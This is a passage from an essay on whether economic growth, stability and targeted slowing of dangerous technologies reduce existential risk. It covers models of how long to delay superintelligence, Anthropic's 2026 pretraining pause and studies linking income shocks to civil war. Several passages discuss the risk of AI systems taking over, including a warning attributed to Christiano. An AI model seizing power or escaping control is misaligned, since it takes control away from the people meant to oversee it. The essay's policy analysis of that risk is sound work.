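But instability also redirects research towards weapons. German chemists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and American scientists tested a bomb in July 1945. Without the war, governments would probably have spent far less on a project that might have failed. The objection is therefore stronger for commercial technology than for weapons. It also fails if an invention carries the same risk whenever it arrives, because stability then does no harm by bringing the invention forward.

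Some upheavals have also led to a safer world. The number of nuclear warheads has fallen from over 64,000 to around 10,000, mostly after the Soviet Union collapsed. After the Second World War, the victors founded the United Nations. Democracy spread from under 10% of countries in 1945 to about half today, and democracies have almost never fought one another. Preserving every government that existed in 1938 would have made the world more stable for a time, but perhaps more dangerous later.

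Relying on disasters to bring reform would be a mistake. The Second World War led to the United Nations, but it also killed 66 million people and produced nuclear weapons. Covid-19 killed millions, yet Ord found that British and American spending on defences against future pandemics remained disappointingly weak. He also argues that people can't learn about existential catastrophe by trial and error, because nobody gets a second attempt.

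### Order, resilience and correcting mistakes

So far, stability has meant only order. These cases are easier to judge if we separate order from resilience and the ability to correct mistakes. Resilience is the ability to keep essential services going, or restore them, after a shock. A society can correct its mistakes if people can discover a harmful policy, criticise it and replace it without a revolution.

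The Soviet bioweapons programme continued for decades in an orderly country, partly because few citizens knew about it and none could vote to end it. A permanent tyranny would have order but no way to correct its mistakes. A world government might also lack resilience, since a mistaken policy on a new disease would apply everywhere at once. Separate countries can make different mistakes and copy whichever policy works.

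Order still matters, because it is hard to run elections, inspections or hospitals during a war. The argument for stability is strongest when stability means peace between countries and lawful changes of power within them, and weakest when it means keeping existing rulers in place. Whether economic growth produces the first kind of stability is a separate question.

### Working on stability or on one risk

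Someone who accepts that stability lowers existential risk may still do more good by working on something else. In his doctoral dissertation, the philosopher Nick Beckstead (2013) distinguishes targeted approaches to shaping the far future, such as stopping an asteroid, from broad ones, such as improving education, which rely on ripple effects that nobody can foresee in detail. In a talk the same year, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, he described broad approaches as improving humanity's capacity to deal with many possible challenges. He thought nobody knew which approach was better.

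Promoting peace is a broad approach because it could reduce risk in many ways, each through a long series of steps. The EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions* collects arguments that broad work has a better historical record than narrow work. An Englishman in 1500 who wanted to prevent the end of the world might have spent his life studying the Devil. He would have done more good by contributing to science or trade, which eventually produced vaccines. Someone in 1800 could not have known which technologies would matter two centuries later, but might have guessed that world peace would.

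Ord replies that most existential risk now comes from technologies developed since the mid-twentieth century, so targeted work has much better targets than it did in 1500. He adds that broad work already receives tens of thousands of times as much funding as targeted work. He told Wiblin and colleagues that the idea of risk factors was dangerous because it could lead people to do generic good work that many others already do.

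Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, find it unclear whether faster growth raises or lowers existential risk, but they think preventing great-power war would clearly reduce the risk from nuclear weapons. Because peace and education also have large immediate benefits, governments and charities already spend heavily on them, and an extra dollar may achieve little. Greaves and Tarsney think some indirect work is still neglected, such as long-term forecasting and health systems in poor countries that could detect a pandemic early.

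80,000 Hours guesses that lowering the chance of great-power conflict by a given amount is at least ten times as hard as doing the same for a specific risk such as a biological catastrophe. If "a given amount" means the same percentage cut, Ord's estimates can be used to compare the two. He puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, so cutting it by 10% would lower total existential risk by about 0.33 percentage points. If war is ten times as hard to reduce, the same effort would cut that risk factor by 1%, lowering total risk by about 0.017 points. The work on pandemics would then reduce total risk twenty times as much. On Ord's figures, work on war would achieve more only if cutting its risk by a given percentage were less than half as hard as doing the same for pandemics.

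That comparison treats work on peace as a single activity, but some of it is quite specific. A reliable hotline between two military headquarters, a procedure for handling a stray aircraft or a new limit on warheads could each lower the chance of war in an identifiable way. Some of this work is also short of money. The MacArthur Foundation used to provide about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction outside government. It has since withdrawn, and some of the experts it supported have changed careers.

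## The case for slowing only dangerous technologies

A government can target particular technologies instead of slowing or speeding up all of them together. For example, it can fund vaccine research while restricting work on engineered viruses. Many people who worry about existential risk accept economic growth but want to slow a few dangerous technologies, especially AI, and speed up those that protect people.

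In 2013, Paul Christiano rejected Yudkowsky's argument against faster economic growth. In November 2026, he warned that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause until security and alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend) have improved greatly, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The two positions are compatible because general growth has little effect on when advanced AI arrives, while a pause delays it directly.

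### Changing the order of inventions

Bostrom named this policy differential technological development in *Existential Risks*. He argued that if a technology could earn a lot of money and needs no rare materials or large factories, somebody will probably develop it even if it is banned. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single violation could be fatal if the technology is a machine that copies itself in the wild. Governments and funders still have some influence over how soon each technology arrives, and so over which comes first. Bostrom wanted them to delay the dangerous ones and speed up the useful ones, especially those that make other technologies less dangerous.

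Suppose a method for making a deadly virus will become widely available in 20 years, and a defence against it in 25. If the hazard during the gap is 1% a year, those five years add about 5 percentage points of risk.

| What people do | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Years exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 20 | Year 25 | 5 |
| Double the speed of all technology | Year 10 | Year 12.5 | 2.5 |
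| Get the defence four years sooner | Year 20 | Year 21 | 1 |
| Hold the danger back five years | Year 25 | Year 25 | 0 |
| Do research that brings the defence forward four years and the danger one | Year 19 | Year 21 | 2 |
| Do research that brings both forward four years | Year 16 | Year 21 | 5 |

In this example, getting one defence four years sooner helps more than doubling the speed of all technology, which would be extremely hard.

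People have steered technology this way before. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, suggests that the followers of Mo Zi in ancient China may have been among the first. They taught cities how to withstand attack, hoping to make wars of conquest impractical. The working-paper version of *Differential technology development*, which Sandberg wrote with four others, gives low-emission technology as a modern precedent. A safer substitute can reduce a danger just as a defence can, since a country with cheap solar power has less reason to burn coal. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, in the later *Differential technology development*, think the approach could guide public research funding, regulation and philanthropy, and that it may be especially promising for synthetic biology and AI.

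### When the same knowledge protects and endangers

Some knowledge can be used both to cause harm and to protect against it. If biologists learn why one virus spreads more easily than another, they can recognise a threatening strain early and start on a vaccine, but someone who wanted to cause a pandemic could use the same finding. If most knowledge is like this, a government that restricts dangerous research will also delay protections such as vaccines, and funding protective research will also add to the danger.

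Part of the policy survives this objection. In the last two rows of the table, research that helps attackers a little and defenders a lot still shortens the exposure, while research that helps both equally leaves it unchanged. Bostrom called the second kind neutral for security, but favoured it when responsible countries developed it first. Much protection also requires no dangerous knowledge. Protective clothing and disease sensors, both on his list of things to promote, can work against a virus that nobody has studied yet. The objection is therefore a reason to fund those first and to examine research on the viruses themselves case by case.

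AI is harder to classify. Techniques that make a model follow instructions more reliably make it safer, but they also make it a better product, which brings in money for the next model. Bostrom's view of AI has changed. In 2002 he listed superintelligence among the technologies to speed up, reasoning that people would have to face its dangers eventually and that having it early would help against other dangers, for example by quickly producing defences against nanotechnology. By 2014 he was wary of faster progress in computer hardware. The 2002 argument holds if superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives, but not if a few more years of safety research would make it much safer.

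McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, calls the 2002 idea a reordering strategy. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, people will have its help when they face engineered pathogens. McAleese objects that hurrying leaves less time for alignment, which could cancel the benefit. He prefers to slow all the dangerous technologies together, which adds time without letting another danger arrive first.

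### How long a delay pays

Delaying superintelligence leaves people exposed for longer to the existential risks it might have removed. Delay allows more time for safety work, which can reduce the risk of the transition itself, but this background risk builds up in the meantime.

Suppose delay at first removes AI risk at a rate of 0.5 percentage points a year. Researchers solve the easier problems first, so this gain halves every five years. All other dangers add 0.1 points a year. Delay keeps paying until the two rates are equal:

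0.5 × 2^(−t/5) = 0.1

t = 5 × log₂(5) ≈ 11.6 years

The table adds up both sides for delays of different lengths.

| Length of delay | AI risk removed (points) | Background risk added (points) | Net reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 11.6 years | 2.9 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 20 years | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 36 years | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0 |
| 50 years | 3.6 | 5.0 | −1.4 |

Missing the best date by several years sacrifices fairly little of the benefit here. A delay of either 5 or 20 years keeps at least three quarters of it, and a delay leaves humanity worse off than no delay only if it lasts longer than about 36 years.

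The best length of delay depends heavily on the inputs. Doubling the initial gain, or halving the background risk, adds exactly five years. If the gain halved every year instead of every five years, further delay would stop reducing total risk after 2.3 years, and if background risk were 0.5 points a year or more, no delay would reduce it. If other new technologies pushed background risk up by 5% a year, the best delay would shrink to 8.6 years, which is a reason to slow those technologies as well.

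McAleese's estimates favour a longer wait. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would cut this by about one percentage point. Using Ord's figures, he put the state risk from nuclear war, climate change, natural disasters and similar threats at only 0.003 points a year. The risk from other new technologies is much larger. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers add up to about 8% this century, or roughly 0.08 points a year if spread evenly. McAleese thought that speeding up AI might be safer if this century total exceeded the risk from AI, or was rising. It seems better to compare how much risk a year's wait adds and removes. On his numbers, it removes about twelve times as much as it adds, even counting the other technologies, but this result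 depends on the one-point yearly reduction, which is a guess.

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, works out the stopping point in general. Humanity's chance of coming through is the chance of surviving until the launch multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well. Waiting lowers the first and raises the second, so the best moment comes when the second is rising, in proportional terms, exactly as fast as the first is falling. If safety work lowers the launch risk at a steady proportional rate k, and the background hazard is h, people should launch when the remaining risk is:

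h / (h + k)

If k is 10% a year and h is 0.1%, that is about 1%. A constant background hazard is eventually fatal, so people in this model should always launch at some point, however dangerous the system is.

Binder's model may also explain why some governments would launch too early. A government that fears nuclear attack counts its own destruction as background risk. If it puts that at 1% a year, by the same formula it should launch once the risk of launching falls to about 9%. Binder warns that publishing a safety technique could therefore do harm. If the technique cut the risk from 15% to 5%, the government would launch at once, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait. But without the technique, the government would have launched anyway about five years later, at 9%, so publishing does harm only if something would have changed in the meantime, such as a more careful developer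 launching first.

### Bostrom's answer for people alive today

Bostrom returned to the timing question in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), considering only the interests of people who already exist. For them the main background danger is ordinary disease and ageing. He supposes that they have 40 years left on average and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400. If the only options were to launch it now or never, launching would raise their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, since a 3% chance of living 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years.

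If people can choose the date, the best wait in his basic model is:

t = (1/r) × ln(p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁))

Here p is the chance of catastrophe from launching today, and r is the rate at which safety work lowers it. The yearly death rate is m₀ (2.5%) before a successful launch and m₁ (0.07%) after it. With p at 50%, launching immediately is best under the formula if safety work removes only 1% of the remaining risk each year, because waiting reduces the risk too little. If safety work removes 10% a year, the best wait is about nine years. If it removes 90%, the best wait is under two years, because most of the risk is soon gone.

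In the middle case, the best time to launch AI depends heavily on whether the aim is to protect people alive today or humanity as a whole. With the same AI and the same safety research, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of nine years and a launch at a 19% risk of catastrophe. Binder's, with a background hazard of 0.1%, gives a wait of about 38 years and a launch at just under 1%. The waits differ because a living person in Bostrom's model has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, while humanity has a far smaller chance of ending. Bostrom left how to minimise existential risk for future work, so his short delays are not evidence that short delays are best for humanity's survival. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström read Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and called that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

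Bostrom's result about when to pause applies more widely. He expects safety research to go fastest after developers have a system capable of artificial general intelligence but before they release it at scale, because researchers could then test the real system and use it to help with the work. Progress would slow once they ran out of easy problems. He sums up the policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, it is best to pause before release for a few months to a few years, and in some it is also worth hurrying to reach that point.

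That advice assumes that developers can stop at the right moment. They would have to recognise it, and their rivals would have to be far enough behind. Bostrom says it is unclear who leads now, and puts any lead at a few months.

### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom also lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Several involve work moving to less careful companies or less cooperative countries, or continuing in secret. A national ban that exempted the armed forces would push AI towards military uses.

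A leading developer can partly answer this by pausing while it is ahead. Such a pause needs no regulator, but it is short and ends when a competitor catches up. In the worked example, a one-year delay gives roughly a fifth of the net benefit of the best delay, assuming that the lead lasts a year and that the developer who catches up is no more reckless. Longer delays need agreements. Bostrom thinks that if American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced, the two sides might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed time, with inspectors checking that the biggest AI data centres were idle.

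Another worry is that hardware and algorithms would keep improving during a pause, creating an "overhang" of unused potential that would let AI leap ahead when the pause ends. After two years without a large training run, the same chips could do the work of nine times as many, at the rate of algorithmic progress that MacAskill and Moorhouse report. McAleese adds that cheaper hardware would let more groups build dangerous systems, including some too small to employ a safety team. He suggests slowing hardware progress as well, though he thinks that would be difficult. Pausing research on algorithms too would shrink the overhang further, but compliance would be much harder to check.

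Opponents of a pause also argue that it would delay the benefits of a successful superintelligence, which might save many of the roughly 170,000 people who die every day. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) fears that after a pause those benefits would never arrive, because AI progress now depends on a surge of investment that would collapse and be hard to restart. This argument partly conflicts with the worry about an overhang. If investors fled, companies would buy far fewer chips, so there would be less of a leap when work resumed. If investors kept funding chip purchases, the benefits would probably still come. A permanent halt remains possible either way, because each new set of leaders might find its own reasons to extend the pause. A pause that expires on a fixed date unless governments renew it would reduce that risk.

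Bostrom warns that enforcing a worldwide ban could also raise the risk of permanent tyranny, because somebody would need the power to find and stop violators everywhere. In the worked example, the best delay would do more harm than good if it raised that risk by more than 1.7 percentage points. Inspecting only very large data centres would be less dangerous than watching everybody, and it might be enough while advanced AI still needs such centres, but not if people could one day run it on home computers. However, an AI race could also concentrate power.

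Timing also affects the politics of a pause. If a pause comes years before it is useful, people may decide it was pointless and refuse the next one. Later warnings may also be taken less seriously if campaigners call for a pause, fail to get one, and no catastrophe follows. But Bostrom allows that even a failed campaign could help, for instance by winning more money for safety research as a compromise.

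### What AI companies are doing in late 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They said every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an essay in September calling for slower AI development. On 30 November he revealed that Anthropic had put off training its next model, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his statement that Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data,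 by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes laws to slow AI development. These would include a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable new model to help build later ones. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

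The AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week delay to the training run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks its model slightly understates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Each day's delay to the run therefore postpones the danger by between one and two hours.

The gap is so large because Anthropic has delayed only one step while the rest of its research continues. Staff and existing models can keep finding better methods during those weeks, so the next model may start late but learn faster. Slowing a technology means slowing whatever limits its progress, and the start date of a single training run apparently isn't the main limit. The delay still gives Anthropic the full six weeks to prepare security for that model, but it gives the whole field only a few extra days to prepare for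 dangerous capabilities. At the worked example's initial rate of 0.5 points a year, six weeks would remove about 0.06 points of risk, while two or three days would remove about 0.003.

Waiting periods do more because they apply again with every new model. Lifland reports that a 14-day wait, kept up throughout the coming acceleration, would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same project's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They conclude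 that Amodei's proposals would fall well short of the year or two he had hoped pacing might gain.

Delaying training runs would build an overhang of better algorithms, so *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a waiting period that restricts what a company does with a new model but lets training continue. Moving researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety is closer still to what Bostrom proposed in 2002. According to a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, Anthropic is doing this with a significant number of researchers.

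In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström argues that Amodei's offer to slow AI development is far too small. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85 km/h when the driver needs to stop.

Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how long it would take to make AI safe. Amodei believes that careful developers can make the risks very small. He estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei thinks this lead leaves room for reasonable precautions, and that America has other ways to hold China back. Lifland expects that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than any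 American lead, so he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would restart the research and go as slowly as he could without losing.

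## Whether growth makes societies more stable

Slowing AI alone would leave most of the economy growing as before. Slowing growth in general might also make wars, coups and state collapse more likely, which would be a reason to favour growth. But rapid growth might itself unsettle societies, in which case slower growth would make them more stable.

The answer may depend on what kind of growth people mean. A country can be rich without getting richer, or grow quickly while most of its people gain nothing. A sudden slump also differs from decades of slow growth.

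### Friedman on rising living standards

In *Capitalism, economic growth & democracy* (2007), the economist Benjamin Friedman argues that people become more tolerant and more democratic when living standards rise for most of them. He says people judge how well off they are by comparing their lives with their own past and with the lives of people around them. He thinks satisfaction from one comparison can partly replace satisfaction from the other. Someone who lives better than ten years ago, and expects to go on improving, cares less about staying ahead of immigrants or minorities. When incomes stop rising, people can feel better off only by outdoing somebody else, and politics becomes more of a fight over how income is divided.

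On this account, the growth rate matters more than the level of income because people get used to whatever they have, so a rich country loses the benefit if it stops growing and a poor country can gain it long before it is rich. South Korea grew very fast for about 25 years after the Korean War, and its military dictatorship gave way to democracy somewhat later.

Most of Friedman's evidence is historical. Americans attacked immigrants in the 1850s, grew friendlier during the industrial expansion after the Civil War, and turned hostile again during the farm depression of the 1880s and 1890s. Congress passed harsh immigration quotas in 1921 and 1924, after two downturns, and replaced them in 1965, during a long expansion. In Germany, the Nazi Party won 2.8% of the vote in 1928, before the Depression, and 37% in July 1932.

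Friedman admits exceptions, such as the Depression, which made America more democratic, perhaps because so many people were suffering together. A list of cases can't show how often the pattern fails, and China fits it poorly. In 2007 Friedman expected China to move towards democracy if it kept up its growth, which then averaged 7% a year per person. Growth has since slowed, but incomes have more than doubled and the Communist Party still rules alone.

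Tolerance and democracy are also different from stability. If Friedman is right, growth should make coups and revolutions less likely, but his argument applies much less to war between countries.

### Olson on rapid growth

In the early 1960s many American officials assumed that growth would make poor countries peaceful. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force* (1963) that fast growth could instead destabilize them. According to a 2006 essay on his article, published under the same title in The American Interest, Olson reasoned that rapid growth draws people into cities, where agitators can reach them easily, and weakens the ties of family, caste and guild. He thought it also creates two groups with reasons to cause trouble: people who become rich without gaining the status or political power to match, and people who fall below the position they grew up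 in.

Olson also thought that rapid growth could make most people poorer for a while. A country has to consume less to invest more, and prices may rise faster than wages. The gains may go to very few people. Suppose five households each earn 10, and after some years of growth they earn 8, 8, 8, 10 and 26. Average income has risen by 20%, but the middle household's income has fallen by 20%.

Olson's examples included Russia before the 1917 revolution and Cuba before Castro. Russia is ambiguous because the historian Alexander Gerschenkron, whom Olson quotes, blamed the revolution on how long the country had taken to industrialise. West Germany and Japan are stronger counterexamples because both grew very quickly after 1945 and remained stable. The American Interest attributes their stability to clear rules, largely imposed by the Allies, and suggests that such rules may also explain why Victorian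 Britain was calmer than Germany.

Olson did not claim that growth alone explains instability. He thought his argument applied best to poor countries, because institutions in industrial societies have already had to cope with rapid change. He recommended slow and steady improvement.

### Who gains from growth

Friedman and Olson disagree less than they seem to. In *The Moral Case for Growth* (2005), Friedman defines growth as a rising standard of living for the clear majority of citizens, whereas Olson described growth in average income that leaves many people behind. The American economy grew between the early 1970s and the early 1990s, but the median family gained little. Friedman partly blames this for the period's hostility to immigrants and its armed anti-government militias.

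A made-up example shows how both men could be right. Suppose changes in household income over a decade follow a bell curve, with about two thirds of households within 20 percentage points of the average change.

| Growth per year | Average gain over ten years | Households that end up poorer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 1% | 10% | 30% |
| 2% | 22% | 14% |
| 4% | 48% | 1% |

In this example, faster growth leaves fewer households poorer, as Friedman would expect, though each extra point of growth helps less than the one before. But if the upheaval of 4% growth widened the spread from 20 points to 50, about 17% of households would end up poorer, more than at 2% growth, which is the case Olson describes. A government that compensated the losers could reduce their number without changing the growth rate.

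### Rain, income and civil war

Poor countries have more civil wars than rich ones. Researchers have offered two main explanations: poor young men have less to lose by joining a rebellion, and poor governments have weak armies and few roads. But war also makes countries poorer, and bad government can cause both war and poverty, so the pattern doesn't prove that higher incomes bring peace.

Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti (2004), in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, looked for changes in income that war could not have caused. They used rainfall, because most African farmers depend on it and war does not affect it. In 41 African countries between 1981 and 1999, they estimated that 10% more rain raised growth by about half a percentage point that year. They then used only the part of growth that rain explained to predict civil conflict, defined as fighting between a government and an armed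 group that killed at least 25 people in a year.

They found that a fall of five percentage points in growth raised the chance of conflict the following year by more than 12 percentage points, nearly half the average chance of 27%. The effect was about the same in richer and more democratic African countries as in others.

The estimate is imprecise, since its standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 2 to 24 points. Rain also predicts growth only weakly, which makes the method less reliable. When Miguel and colleagues compared growth with conflict directly, without using rainfall, they found little connection. They suggest that errors in African income statistics may have hidden the connection, but acknowledge some doubt about this.

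In a comment also called *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, Ciccone objected to their use of year-to-year changes in rainfall. If a country gets 1,300 millimetres in one year and its usual 1,000 in the next, rainfall has fallen by 23%, but there has been no drought. Any conflict that followed might have more to do with the unusually wet year. Ciccone argued that higher rainfall went with more conflict. Miguel and Satyanath replied in *Understanding Transitory Rainfall Shocks, Economic Growth and Civil Conflict* that this result rested on faulty computer code and outdated conflict data, and failed obvious checks. Their own results also weaken when they use the level of rainfall instead of its change, so the original estimate is suggestive at best.

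Even if the estimate is right, it applies only to sudden falls in income. The main calculation compares each country's bad years with its own better years, after removing its long-run trend. So it can't show whether a country that grows steadily at 1% is less stable than one that grows steadily at 2%.

### Coffee, oil and the start of wars

World commodity prices provide another test, since a civil war in one small exporter rarely changes the price of coffee. Bazzi and Blattman (2014), in *Economic Shocks and Conflict*, studied 65 commodities and 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007. They found that changes in export prices had no effect on whether new conflicts began, even when the changes were large and the country was already at high risk. Rising prices did seem to make existing wars somewhat shorter and less deadly.

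Higher commodity prices could affect conflict in several ways that partly offset each other. In slides about the study, *Commodity Price Shocks and Conflict*, Bazzi (2014) explains that higher prices raise wages, which makes fighting less attractive, and give governments more money to suppress rebels. But they also make control of the state more valuable and can help rebels pay for weapons.

*Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War* (Ciccone, 2025) reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion about farm goods. Bazzi and Blattman had weighted each commodity by its recent share of a country's exports. Unrest that precedes a war can change those shares, so Ciccone held them fixed. He found that a typical rise in farm prices (about 20% over three years) lowered the yearly chance of a new civil war by 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points, or roughly 30% of the usual risk. When the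 shares were allowed to change, the effect was much smaller and could easily have been due to chance. However, Bazzi's slides report that the original results did not depend on whether the shares were fixed at their 1980 values, so the two analyses may differ for other reasons too.

The wider literature supports distinguishing between commodities. In *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?*, Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2020) searched more than 3,300 records and found 46 studies that used price changes as natural experiments. They could put 88 estimates from 37 of these studies on a common scale. The table shows how much conflict changes, in standard deviations, when a price rises by one standard deviation.

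| Commodity | Estimates | Average across these studies | Average allowing for real differences between studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm goods | 45 | −0.021 | −0.009 |
| Oil and gas | 13 | +0.010 | +0.010 |
| Minerals dug by small-scale miners | 16 | +0.004 | +0.004 |
| Minerals from commercial mines | 4 | 0.000 | +0.003 |
| Several types together | 10 | +0.004 | +0.006 |
| Overall | 88 | −0.001 | +0.004 |

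Higher farm prices reduce conflict, probably because farming employs many people who might otherwise fight. Higher oil prices increase it, probably because oil employs few people but brings great wealth to whoever controls it. In Colombia, for example, higher coffee prices reduced violence in coffee-growing areas, while higher oil prices increased it in oil-producing ones. All the effects are small, though, and the one for farm goods is no longer statistically significant in the last column, which is the better guide to places that nobody has studied.

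*The Economic Origins of Conflict in Africa* (McGuirk and Burke, 2017) found that higher food prices reduced fighting over territory in food-producing areas but increased fighting over crops. GDP can rise in all of these cases, so a country's growth rate alone is a poor guide to its risk of civil war.

### Slumps and politics in rich countries

Rich democracies rarely have civil wars, but economic trouble can still change their politics. According to Friedman, the Depression hit Germany harder than any other European country, and the Nazi vote rose sharply soon afterwards. France's repressive Vichy government, which collaborated with the Nazis, followed a long stagnation, but Germany had also just defeated France in war. Stagnation also preceded the Matignon Accords, ambitious reforms that France adopted in the 1930s, which Friedman counts among the exceptions to his rule.

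The German case is a reason to fear deep slumps, but it is weak evidence against slower growth. An economy can grow at 1% for decades without a crisis, while a credit boom that raises growth for a few years may end in one. A larger vote for extremists isn't itself instability, but an extremist party that wins power may later refuse to give it up.

Friedman's mechanism also implies that people whose families are moving up should be less inclined to see another group's gain as their own loss, a belief known as zero-sum thinking. American politics in the 1990s fits this. When incomes stagnated early in the decade, there were efforts in states such as Florida and Texas to deny public benefits even to legal immigrants. Immigration faded as an issue once the economy grew strongly again. A few episodes can't establish how much a lower national growth rate would change people's views, or whether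 that change would lead to violence.

### From civil wars to nuclear powers

Most of the careful research is on civil wars in poor countries, but the wars that most threaten human survival would probably involve nuclear powers. Miguel and colleagues left wars between countries out of their analysis. Their main explanation, that poor young men join militias when they can't find work, doesn't apply to a war that a few leaders might start with missiles.

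The findings are more relevant to poor nuclear-armed states. Pakistan, for example, has modest incomes and a long history of insurgency. A deep slump there could weaken the government's control over its nuclear weapons, even if no other country wanted a war.

Average effects may also be the wrong thing to study. The American Interest compares them to the record of the Comet, the first passenger jet. Engineers were right that it would fly safely most of the time, but a few crashed. If growth calmed 117 countries and led the remaining one into a nuclear war, a statistical study would still show that growth promotes peace.

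### When one power overtakes another

Growth also changes which countries are strongest. Germany before 1914 was the strongest and fastest-growing power in Europe, and its leaders wanted political influence to match. The American Interest argues that this made Germany assertive, and that it became aggressive when its leaders began to fear that Russia's growing population and industry would let it overtake them. The essay, published in 2006, argues that China posed little immediate danger, but describes a similar possible future in which an ageing China fears a rising India and its government uses foreign policy to win popular support.

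The war suggests that differences between countries' growth rates may matter more than the world's average, though one case can't establish a general rule. Suppose an established power has twice the output of a rising one, and they grow at 2% and 5% a year respectively. The rising power catches up in about 24 years. If both grow two percentage points faster, it still takes about 24 years, because the gap between their growth rates is the same.

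If both growth rates halve, catching up takes 47 years. The two countries also spend about 30 years, instead of about 15, close to parity (with the smaller economy at least 80% the size of the larger). If rivalry near parity carries a constant yearly risk of war, slower growth doubles the total risk. But if the danger comes mainly from leaders having too little time to agree on a new balance of power, the extra years could make war less likely.

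The effects of a policy that slowed only one of the two countries would be harder to predict. It might prevent one from overtaking the other, or it might persuade the slower country's leaders to fight before their position got worse.

### Is there a stable speed?

Some supporters of growth think stagnation is the greater political danger. In the discussion of Daniel's *Progress studies vs. longtermist EA* (2021), Peter Hartree reports that the investor Peter Thiel called continued stagnation in the rich world a one-way path to apocalypse. Thiel accepted that innovation might also lead to catastrophe, but thought it at least gave people a chance. Hartree believes the economist Tyler Cowen has a similar worry about the politics of stagnation.

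Ord considers a milder version of this view in a footnote to *On the Value of Advancing Progress*. The world may be most stable when the economy grows steadily at 3% to 5% a year, and less stable when growth is too slow, just as a bicycle needs some speed to stay upright. Ord finds this plausible, but points out that it supports faster growth only up to a point. Speeding up would make an economy growing at 2% more stable, but might make one already growing at 5% less stable.

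None of the conflict studies tests that range. They provide some evidence that sudden losses of income are dangerous in poor countries. Friedman and Olson both give reasons to care how widely people share the gains from growth. A country might become more stable by preventing deep slumps and helping people who lose their jobs than by raising growth from 2% to 3%.

Ord also argues that a growth rate can be good for stability but bad for survival. If faster progress also brings forward humanity's end, he writes, its supporters could say at most that "we need to do it anyway to avoid collapse". In the earlier invented example, a great-power war had a 20% chance of happening and would add four percentage points to existential risk if it did. If faster growth cut the chance of war to 18%, existential risk would fall by 0.08 points. But if the same growth also raised the risk from new technologies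 by 0.1 points, total existential risk would rise by 0.02 points, even though war had become less likely.

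## Whether richer societies buy enough extra safety

Economic growth gives people more money to spend on safety. The optimistic models of growth depend on a wealth effect, in which people give up a larger share of what they could consume to reduce danger as they grow richer. Individuals clearly do this when they pay more for safe cars and good hospitals as their incomes rise. But the effect may be too weak to secure humanity's survival, and it may not extend to dangers that threaten everyone at once.

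### What people pay to stay alive

Suppose 1,000 workers each give up $10,000 in pay for a job with a 1 in 1,000 lower chance of death. Together they give up $10 million to prevent one expected death, so economists put the value of a statistical life at $10 million. This value's income elasticity is the percentage by which it rises when income rises by 1%.

In the model by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, humanity can survive in the long run only if gamma is above 1. Their formula for wellbeing ties gamma to the value of life:

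elasticity = gamma + (yearly consumption / value of a year of life)

They set the value of a year of life today at about four times yearly consumption, which makes the last term 0.25. The elasticity must therefore be above 1.25, though this threshold falls towards 1 as people grow richer. With an elasticity of 0.6, richer people would still pay more for safety, but the increase would be too small.

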